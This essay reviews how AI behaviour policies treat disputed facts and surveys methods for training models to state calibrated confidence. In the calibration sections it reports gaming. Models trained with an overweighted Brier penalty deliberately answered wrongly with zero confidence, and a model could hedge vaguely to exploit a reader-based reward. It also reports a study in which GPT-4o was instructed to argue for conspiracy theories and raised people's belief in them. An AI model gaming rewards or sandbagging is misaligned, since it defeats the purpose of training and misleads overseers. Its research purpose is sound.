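On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). People can still ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. Honesty now includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty.

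OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style and now wants style to adapt to people's preferences. That could affect how models handle disputed facts, since hedging is partly a matter of style. Someone who prefers a confident tone should get shorter sentences and fewer apologies, but should still learn that the studies conflict.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The older example about tall people has the same weakness.

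OpenAI's account of the Spec describes a better kind of example, one close to the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. For disputed facts, a useful pair would be whether vaccines cause autism and whether fluoride exposure before birth lowers reasoning scores. The questions sound alike, but the first calls for a flat "no" and the second for an explanation that the evidence is weak.

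Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. A rule for contested claims would be a reasonable request.

### Why a ranking of answers isn't enough

The October 2025 Spec's section on expressing uncertainty ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

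The ranking gives an order but no values, and the values determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −1, and let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. These numbers are only illustrative. The expected values are then:

confident answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

hedged answer: 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.3p − 0.5

The confident answer is better than the hedged one when 2p − 1 is greater than 1.3p − 0.5, that is, when p is above 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. Between 38% and 71% the hedged answer is best, and below 38% giving no answer is best.

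Other values ranked in the same order lead to very different behaviour. In the next table, a hedged wrong answer is always worth −0.5 and a confident right answer 1.

| Hedged right answer | Confident wrong answer | Give no answer | Hedge | Answer confidently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1 | below 38% | 38% to 71% | above 71% |
| 0.8 | −5 | below 38% | 38% to 96% | above 96% |
| 0.2 | −1 | below 50% | never | above 50% |

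Two developers could both follow the ranking and still train very different models. One who chose the values in the last row would train a model that never hedges, while one who chose those in the middle row would train a model that hedges on almost everything it isn't sure of.

Whether a model should hedge depends on how much a hedge detracts from a right answer compared with how much harm it prevents when the answer is wrong. In the first row, these values are 0.2 and 0.5. People tend to rely on both plain and confident answers, so a hedge on a wrong answer can save a reader from a serious mistake. That argues for requiring high confidence before a model drops the hedge in medicine, and less for trivia. OpenAI similarly asks for more explicit doubt when a wrong answer could do serious harm.

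The ranking also assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. On a contested claim, the best answer may be "the experts are divided". A grader could count this as no answer, because it doesn't choose between yes and no, or as a hedged answer that nobody can mark. A grader could also count it as a confident right answer to a slightly different question, which is what the evidence shows.

Only the last reading gives the model a reason to describe a dispute properly. "The studies of prenatal exposure conflict" is a factual statement that the model can make without hedging and a grader can check against the studies. A policy could therefore keep the ranking and add that an accurate account of the evidence is a complete answer when the underlying claim is unsettled.

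OpenAI also lists five causes of uncertainty: gaps in the model's knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear requests, questions that the nature of the world makes unanswerable, and predictions. Disagreement among experts is not on the list. The fluoride dispute does not fit under gaps in the model's knowledge, because the gap is in the research and would remain even if the model had been trained on every study.

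The suggested phrases have the same limitation. Most are about the model itself, such as "I'm not sure", "I believe" and "If my sources are correct". A parent who reads "I believe fluoride is safe before birth" may conclude that scientists know and the chatbot doesn't, so "Scientists haven't settled this" would be more informative.

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should mention uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. This is sensible when a parent is deciding what water to drink during pregnancy. But doubt about the date of an archaeological site rarely changes anyone's behaviour, so a model could follow the rule and still present a disputed date as settled. The same problem arises in much of history and basic science.

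### Measuring whether models follow the rules

Even a well-written rule does little if models don't follow it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the company's Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scored each response five times from 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

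The test has fewer than three conversations per part of the Spec, so a high overall score is weak evidence that a model handles uncertainty well. The conversations are also simple and everyday, and Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The grader comes from the same developer as the models, so it may miss the same errors they do on contested claims.

Their grader had the whole Spec to work from, but it marked more accurately when each conversation came with a short note on what a good answer must contain. If even a strong model benefits from such notes in simple cases, a general instruction to be objective is unlikely to be enough for a disputed topic like fluoride.

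### Anthropic puts evidence above official positions

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on explained principles and less on rules. It calls for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even if this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". This instruction addresses the concern that safety training makes models lean towards official positions. When an official body reassures the public more firmly than its evidence allows, a model that follows the constitution should remain uncertain.

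The constitution also tells Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it has. This would correct wording that is firmer than the model's confidence, but it wouldn't correct confidence that training had already inflated, because the wording would match it.

The instruction therefore depends on how well the model weighs evidence, and in UNESCO's climate tests, even the strongest models did this unreliably. Such a model will sometimes depart from an official position because it has misread a study. The official position will sometimes be wrong too, but a panel of specialists has usually read more of the literature and read it more carefully than a model answering from memory.

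Under the constitution's guidance on even-handedness, Claude should hold back its own opinion mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic explicitly rejects false balance. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it.

However, grouping questions where the evidence is ambiguous with questions where people's values differ creates a problem. Someone who asks whether abortion is wrong may not want Claude's opinion, but a parent who asks about fluoride probably does want its best estimate. A model that treated the two alike might only list studies on each side, whereas the instruction to be calibrated favours saying which conclusion is more likely and how strongly the evidence supports it. A clearer policy would tell the model to be reticent about value questions and calibrated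 about factual ones.

### The US government's terms for the models it buys

The US federal government has also written a rule on disputed facts, although it applies only to models that federal agencies buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets out two principles it calls truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The truth-seeking principle requires models to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

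That phrase covers a case missing from OpenAI's list. Information on fluoride exposure before birth is incomplete because few studies exist. Where good studies of a question reach opposite results, the information is also contradictory. The order doesn't specify what makes information reliable or how a model should express uncertainty.

In guidance issued in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write both principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documents about their models, such as usage policies and summaries of how a model works. This makes a vendor's account of its model easier to check. But an agency can't tell from these documents whether the model states the right amount of doubt. It would have to test the model on contested questions.

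The order doesn't define truth as the government's view, but the government is both a customer and a party to many disputes about health and climate. A company that could lose a contract over an answer has a reason to favor the current administration's view, which may change after an election even if the evidence hasn't.

### A rule about the origin of COVID-19

A well-known test of rules tied to official positions came from social media before chatbots were widely used. On February 8, 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health bodies, Facebook added several claims to the list of COVID-19 falsehoods it would remove. One was that the virus was "man-made or manufactured". The next day, an international team that the WHO had sent to Wuhan said a laboratory incident was extremely unlikely.

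On May 26, 107 days after the ban, Facebook stopped removing the claim, citing the continuing investigations. The same day, President Biden said US intelligence agencies were divided on the virus's origin and gave them 90 days to report again. Later assessments by those agencies and a WHO advisory group did not settle the question.

| Date | Body | Origin it considered more likely | Stated confidence |
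|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four US intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Natural contact with an infected animal | Low |
| August 2021 | One US agency, later identified as the FBI | A laboratory incident | Moderate |
| February 2023 | US Department of Energy | A laboratory incident | Low |
| January 2025 | CIA | A research-related incident | Low |
| June 2025 | WHO advisory group | Spread from animals, with a laboratory incident not ruled out | No level given |

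The banned claim that the virus was man-made was still probably false, but Facebook was wrong to treat it as certainly false. A natural virus that escaped from a laboratory would not be man-made. In August 2021 most of the US agencies judged, with low confidence, that the virus had probably not been genetically engineered, and they also agreed that nobody had developed it as a weapon.

The case also shows how a narrow rule can affect claims it doesn't cover. Many people didn't distinguish the claim that the virus was engineered from the claim that it escaped from a laboratory, so a ban on the first cast suspicion on the second. A language model trained on a few firm denials that the virus was engineered could easily generalize in the same way and deny that it came from a laboratory.

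Deferring to a different official body wouldn't have solved the problem. In April 2025 the White House replaced government web pages on COVID-19 with one that presented a laboratory leak as the virus's true origin. A model that always followed the most prominent official position in the United States would have gone from firmly rejecting a laboratory leak in early 2021 to firmly asserting it four years later. During that time, most of the intelligence agencies that took a side did so with low confidence.

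A fair answer could report the official assessments without adopting any one of them: "Nobody has established where the virus came from. In 2025 a WHO advisory group judged that the evidence favored spread from animals, while the CIA leaned towards a research-related incident, with low confidence. US intelligence agencies agree that it was not developed as a weapon." This answer is firm that the virus was not developed as a weapon, because the agencies agree on that, and openly uncertain about the rest.

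A mistake is also harder to reverse in a model than in a moderation policy. Facebook could change its rule in a day and tell its moderators to stop. A developer who has trained a model to deny a claim has to retrain it or patch its instructions, and the patch may not cover every related question. Older versions may also stay in use for months. A rule that may need to change is therefore safer in the model's instructions, or in material it looks up, than in thousands of training examples.

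### The case for firm rules

Facebook made its list because vaccination campaigns were just beginning, false claims about the virus were spreading quickly, and its thousands of moderators needed a rule they could apply in seconds. If it had told them to weigh the evidence themselves, they would have treated identical posts differently.

An explicit rule is also easier to criticize. Anyone could read the line about man-made viruses and argue that it was too strong, and Facebook could then delete it. If the company had relied on unwritten judgement, critics would have had to infer the error from many separate decisions. OpenAI similarly argues for its Spec that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people could not debate where the boundaries should lie, and those decisions would be left to the model.

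Firm rules might also help models keep to correct answers when users push back. In UNESCO's tests, every model gave up at least some correct answers on climate science when a user disagreed. A model told plainly that human activity is warming the climate has an explicit statement to rely on, whereas one told to keep an open mind may treat a user's insistence as evidence.

If a policy tells a model to firmly deny every claim that resembles known misinformation, the number of errors depends on how many of those claims are contested. Suppose a model is asked about 100 such claims, of which 90 are settled falsehoods and 10 are contested. If it firmly denies them all, it makes 10 errors, all of them false certainty. If it instead judges each claim separately and is right 90% of the time on both kinds, it also makes 10 errors, presenting 9 settled falsehoods as open and 1 contested claim as settled.

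In this example, judgement produces fewer errors only if the share of contested claims is larger than the model's own error rate. With 40 contested claims out of 100, the firm rule produces 40 errors and the model's judgement still produces 10. So a firm rule makes sense for narrow topics where almost every doubtful claim is false, such as drinking bleach to cure an infection, but much less sense for a broad category such as "health misinformation".

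Some errors are worse than others, which a simple count doesn't reflect. A developer could reasonably accept some false certainty on the most dangerous topics, provided it keeps the list of those topics short.

### What a requirement to be accurate can do

Some evidence suggests that simply instructing a model to be accurate has a large effect. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue for or against it.

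A version of the model with its safeguards removed raised participants' belief in conspiracy theories when told to argue for them as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against them. The standard version had very similar effects, so OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop it from promoting conspiracy theories on request. Participants also rated the model more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy, so a developer that trained on such ratings could reward that behaviour.

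When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much less able to increase people's belief in conspiracies. A follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims also reversed the beliefs that the model had created. The accuracy instruction limits what the model can use as support without naming any forbidden claims, and false theories tend to have little true support.

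For contested claims, a policy has to require completeness as well as accuracy, meaning that the model mentions the strongest evidence against its conclusion. This is because accurate facts exist on both sides. A model told to argue that fluoride is dangerous could cite the 2026 study of mothers, describe it correctly and leave out the Wisconsin survey of 10,000 people. A model told to argue that fluoride is harmless could cite the survey and leave out the study. Both answers would mislead, even though every sentence in them would be accurate.

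OpenAI already lists selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints among the ways a model might push its own agenda, so extending that standard to evidence would be a small change. But Costello and colleagues tested models that had been told to persuade, so their experiments don't show how much an accuracy rule would change answers to ordinary questions.

### Drafting options and their costs

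The simplest option is to tell the model to follow named authorities, such as national health agencies. Graders can apply this rule consistently, and it will usually produce correct answers. But the model then repeats any overstatement the authorities make, and it has no instruction for cases where they disagree, as they did over the origin of COVID-19.

At the other extreme, a policy can tell the model to base its answers on its own assessment of the evidence. The model can then recognize an official error early and revise its answer when new studies appear. But its answers become less predictable, since two versions of the same model may weigh a study differently, and an outsider will find it hard to tell whether a departure from the official position is well founded or a mistake. This option becomes more attractive as models get better at judging evidence, so a developer should test that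 ability before relying on it.

As a compromise, the policy could tell the model to start from the official position but move away from it when recognized bodies disagree, when the body that issued the position rates its own confidence as low, or when major research has appeared since that body last reviewed the evidence. Fluoride meets at least the last condition. The weakness of that condition is that new studies appear all the time, so the policy would have to specify what counts as major research. The model would also often need to search for it, which takes time and can turn up poor sources.

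Developers could also maintain a short list of claims the model should treat as settled, with the reasons for each and a review date. The list would help prevent false balance where it would do most harm. But someone would have to keep it up to date, and governments and campaigners would press for additions. The policy should also state that a claim's absence from the list doesn't make it contested, or a model may start to treat ordinary facts as open questions.

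Whichever of these a developer chooses, the policy needs a rule for wording the answer. One version might read:

> If informed experts disagree about a factual claim, or the evidence is weak, give the best-supported answer first. Then explain how strong the evidence is and what the disagreement is about. Attribute official positions to the bodies that hold them, with the date and any stated confidence. Call a claim false only when the evidence against it is strong.

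The model could still reject the claim that vaccines cause autism, because the evidence against it is strong. On fluoride, it would have to distinguish ordinary childhood exposure from exposure before birth. In February 2021, it could have reported that the WHO's team considered a laboratory incident an extremely unlikely source of COVID-19, without presenting the team's view as proof.

This wording would make many answers longer, and some people would find the extra detail tiresome. It also gives the model an easy way to avoid taking a position, because "experts disagree" is safe to write about almost anything, including evolution. To discourage that, the developer could require the model to name a serious study or a specific unresolved question on the other side before it describes a claim as disputed.

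The developer would then need examples close to the boundary, in matched pairs like the one about vaccines and fluoride, with notes telling the grader what each answer must contain. This is probably the most expensive part, because specialists have to agree on what the evidence supports before anyone can write the notes. When they disagree, the note could require the model to describe both positions accurately and tell the grader not to score which one it favours. The examples also need review dates, since a single large study of fluoride exposure before birth could make the approved answer wrong.

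## Can training reward a model for stating the right amount of doubt?

A behaviour policy can call for the right amount of doubt, but a model learns from the scores its answers get in training, and most of those scores don't depend on how much doubt an answer expresses. Researchers have therefore built rewards that are highest, on average, when a model states its true chance of being right. These rewards often work well on questions with answer keys. With a small change, they could also apply to contested claims, though nobody seems to have tried this.

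### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, has this property. Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model states a confidence of q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

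0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q² = 0.24 + (q − 0.6)²

The 0.24 stays whatever the model states, but the second part disappears when q is 60%. Claiming 100% raises the expected penalty to 0.40.

A reward that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one does not favor accurate statements of confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, it earns 0.6 points on average whether the model states 60% or 100% confidence.

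A reward that takes stated confidence into account can still encourage a model to overstate its certainty. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalizing the absolute difference between confidence and outcome rather than its square. Under that penalty, a model that is right 60% of the time would lose 0.48 points on average by stating 60% confidence but only 0.40 by stating 100%, so training would push it towards stating 100%.

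### Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty to the usual reward for correctness. In their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about a question and gives an answer. It then analyses how sure it should be and writes a confidence between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer against the key and computes

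reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Answer | 90% confidence | 50% confidence | 10% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Wrong | −0.81 | −0.25 | −0.01 |

Damani and colleagues prove that a model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence is also p, and it then equals p − p(1 − p), or p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.49, and one with a 40% chance receives 0.16. A model that gave obviously wrong answers with 0% confidence would be well calibrated but would receive a reward of 0. The proof describes the ideal result, which real training may not reach.

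The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on six datasets it had not trained on, covering trivia, maths, common sense and graduate-level science. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence.

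| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

MIT EECS's own article on the work, *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, reports that calibration error fell by up to 90%, which is consistent with the result on HotpotQA. On the unfamiliar datasets it fell by a little over half, leaving an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy, which is still large. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the model could still give high confidence to several answers that contradict one another.

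Most of the gain came from the reward. When the researchers merely asked the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty, its HotpotQA error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

### When wrong answers pay

The guarantee depends on the balance between the two parts of the reward. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports that when a small Qwen model was trained with only this penalty, its accuracy fell almost to zero on every dataset.

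Doubling the penalty changes the expected reward for an answer with accurate confidence to p − 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so on harder questions a model scores better by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence, which earns zero. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. When correctness and the penalty had equal weight, as in RLCR, accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained only for correctness.

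RLCR may still lose some accuracy on difficult maths. Ma and colleagues reward a model's reasoning and its stated confidence separately, and report 4.3% higher accuracy than RLCR across five maths benchmarks.

### Repairing a finished model

Many developers have only a finished model, so they cannot use model merging, which requires the base model. They can still train the finished model further. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, training four models with seven or eight billion parameters each on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The ECE of the models' answer probabilities fell from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07. It also fell on a science test not used in the training, and the models' general answers stayed about as good as before.

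The basic version of Xiao and colleagues' calibration-aware fine-tuning is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the correct letters. Adding an explicit calibration term to it made little difference. They needed that term in a second version, which also trained the models to predict the question text and raised one Llama model's accuracy from 62% to 83%. In that version, a program groups questions by the model's confidence, measures accuracy in each group, and trains the model to bring its confidence closer to that accuracy. Training on the calibration term alone reduced the model to random guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy.

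### Rewarding what a reader concludes

Calibrating a model's stated confidence or its probabilities for multiple-choice answers doesn't make its paragraphs sound less sure. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) had already tried to train Llama 2 7B to express calibrated confidence in the prose itself.

They first sampled many paragraphs on the same topic. A stronger model merged these into one paragraph that expressed more confidence in the claims that appeared more often, and they trained Llama on the merged paragraphs. Then, during reinforcement learning, a second model read each of Llama's paragraphs and assigned probabilities to possible answers to a related trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, which is also a proper scoring rule. This reward depends on what a reader would conclude,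 so it works for any wording.

Human readers made better calibrated predictions from these paragraphs than from paragraphs by a model trained only to be factual. In tests that used language models as readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions and to biographies of 500 people.

The prose was awkward, with many percentages. A biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, who was born in South Africa, contained the sentence "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland." Band and colleagues also noticed that their models made more imprecise claims, which are easier to get right. On a contested topic, a model could exploit this by writing that fluoride "can have various effects".

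### Newer methods and a released model

Some methods extend the reward to new settings. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states while reasoning. *CalibraRL* (2026) trains models that answer from retrieved documents, combining a Brier-shaped penalty with a reward for declining to answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to give a range of possible answers, which is closer to what someone needs when experts disagree.

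Other researchers have turned Kalai and colleagues' marking scheme into a reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave a model a confidence threshold for answering in each prompt and penalized errors accordingly. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports finer control over refusals with a different reward. With such control, a hospital could set a higher threshold than a quiz app without retraining the model. But the threshold only determines when the model declines to answer, not how it describes a dispute.

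It isn't clear that these rewards beat simpler training. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model that chooses among fixed options, compared a Brier-type reward with supervised training in three runs. The reward gave a lower expected calibration error each time (0.064 to 0.093, against 0.079 to 0.100). In the first run of *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026), however, accuracy on a five-point rating task fell from 64% to 11%. Four later, more careful versions avoided this drop, but on unfamiliar types of question none beat supervised fine-tuning plus a temperature adjustment.

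*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that when the right answer is in the data, a developer can apply the scoring rule directly to the model's probabilities and reach the same optimum as reinforcement learning, without the noise of trial and error. Ordinary prose has no single probability to adjust, so the case for reinforcement learning is stronger there.

The same paper describes one released model, TypeSafe's Jev, whose training the company calls "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions". The details are not public, but according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the training data consists of structured decisions with checkable answers. No developer of a leading chat assistant seems to have announced a similar reward.

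### Replacing the answer key with a degree of evidence

All these methods require knowing which answers are right. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* suggests agreement among a model's own answers as a possible substitute, but agreement measures only consistency. The calibration reward in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) carries a related danger. Used alone, it gives the right answer the lowest score when only one sampled answer is right and no two answers agree. The full method adds a reward for correctness, so it still requires an answer key.

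But a Brier-type reward can also score replies against a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a panel judges that the evidence supports a claim at 70%. Treating the claim as having a 70% chance of being true gives an expected penalty for each possible reply.

| Stated probability that the claim is true | Expected penalty | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
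| 70% | 0.21 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The developer can use the last column as the penalty, since it is the squared distance from 70%. Ma and colleagues already use a target of this kind in maths. If a model solves a problem in five of eight attempts, its success rate of 62.5% is part of the target for its confidence. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) likewise grades long answers on several levels of correctness.

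A graded target for a fixed claim also removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because the model can't swap the claim for one that is certainly false. The developer can therefore weight the penalty as heavily as necessary. The excess penalty for claiming 100% is only 0.09, so if a reward model scores unhedged answers 1 point higher, the developer would have to multiply the penalty by more than 11 to outweigh that difference.

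A developer could apply this to prose by borrowing the reader from Band and colleagues. This second model would read an answer about fluoride and estimate from it how likely the claim is. The further the estimate was from the panel's figure, the more points the answer would lose. A flat denial would lose many points, but an evasive answer would lose very few, because an uninformative answer might lead the reader to estimate 50%, for a penalty of just 0.04. The developer would need to give separate marks for explaining what the studies found.

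### Who decides that the evidence supports 70%?

The training target for a contested claim should come from the probabilities experts assign to it, not from the share of experts who think it is probably true. Suppose 70 of 100 toxicologists say a claim is probably true. If those 70 put its probability at 55% and the other 30 put it at 45%, the average is 52%. If the 70 put it at 95% and the other 30 at 40%, the average is 78.5%. A model trained towards 70% in both cases would learn to predict the vote instead of how likely the experts think the claim is.

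The experts don't have to agree on a number, because training a model with a squared penalty on each expert's figure in turn leads it to their average. The notes for graders would still have to mark the claims experts disagree on.

Existing ratings are cheaper than a new panel but harder to turn into numbers. The IPCC, for instance, uses "likely" for anything from 66% upwards. If a developer accepted any figure in that range, other rewards could push the model's stated confidence to 99%. An upper limit of 90%, where "very likely" begins, would prevent this.

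Because the choice of experts can bias the result, a developer should publish each target with the experts' names, reasons and a date, so that outsiders can object.

Targets also go out of date. One remedy is to put the relevant studies in the prompt and take the target from experts who have read the same studies. The model would then practise weighing evidence, and a developer could add new research without retraining. This would be expensive, since experts would have to review hundreds of sets of studies.

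### From quizzes to disputed claims

A developer could skip the panels if calibration learned on quizzes carried over to disputed topics, but nobody seems to have published a test of this. The unfamiliar datasets in the RLCR experiments all had answer keys, and much of the improvement disappeared even on those.

Calibration learned on trivia questions may also transfer poorly to contested claims. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty that comes from an ambiguous question from uncertainty that comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, which more training data or a search could reduce. The doubt about fluoride exposure before birth comes from a gap in the research, so it fits neither category. On a trivia quiz, a model can become well calibrated by lowering its confidence on unfamiliar subjects. Fluoride is a very familiar subject, so the same habit would make the model more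 confident. The HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs are more promising for training because the model must detect that the evidence is incomplete.

Damani and colleagues have released their models, so a first test would take little work. Researchers could give the RLCR model and the one trained on right-or-wrong rewards the same IPCC statements with the confidence labels hidden, then see which model better separates weak findings from strong ones. They should score the prose as well as the stated confidence, because RLCR puts the confidence in a separate field. A model could write "fluoride is harmless" in its answer and record 60% confidence in a field the user never sees.

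### Should every benchmark report calibration?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that developers neglect calibration largely because they don't measure it. A calibration score needs only the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right, and most benchmarks can already supply both. They want every benchmark result and major leaderboard to include a calibration score, and reviewers to treat a missing score like missing training details. They add that wrong confidence also harms research that relies on model judges, machine-written training data or methods that select examples by confidence.

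One objection is that developers could improve the score without improving the assistant. For example, a model that guessed randomly in Xiao and colleagues' study had an ECE near zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recognize this weakness of ECE, and reporting the Brier score alongside it would help. But a developer could still improve both scores by fitting a temperature to the benchmark, which would hardly affect the assistant's prose.

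Kalai and colleagues' doubts about separate tests also apply to a separate calibration score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider their proposal compatible with penalizing wrong answers in the main tests, and a benchmark could easily adopt both.

Neither scheme covers contested claims. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that researchers have not yet agreed on how to define confidence and correctness in free-form text, and they propose starting with simpler tasks. That is sensible, but a developer might present a good score on exam questions as proof that its assistant handles disputed science well. A separate test could use a few hundred claims rated by experts and report how far readers' conclusions differ from the experts' ratings. It should give both the average size of the difference and its direction.
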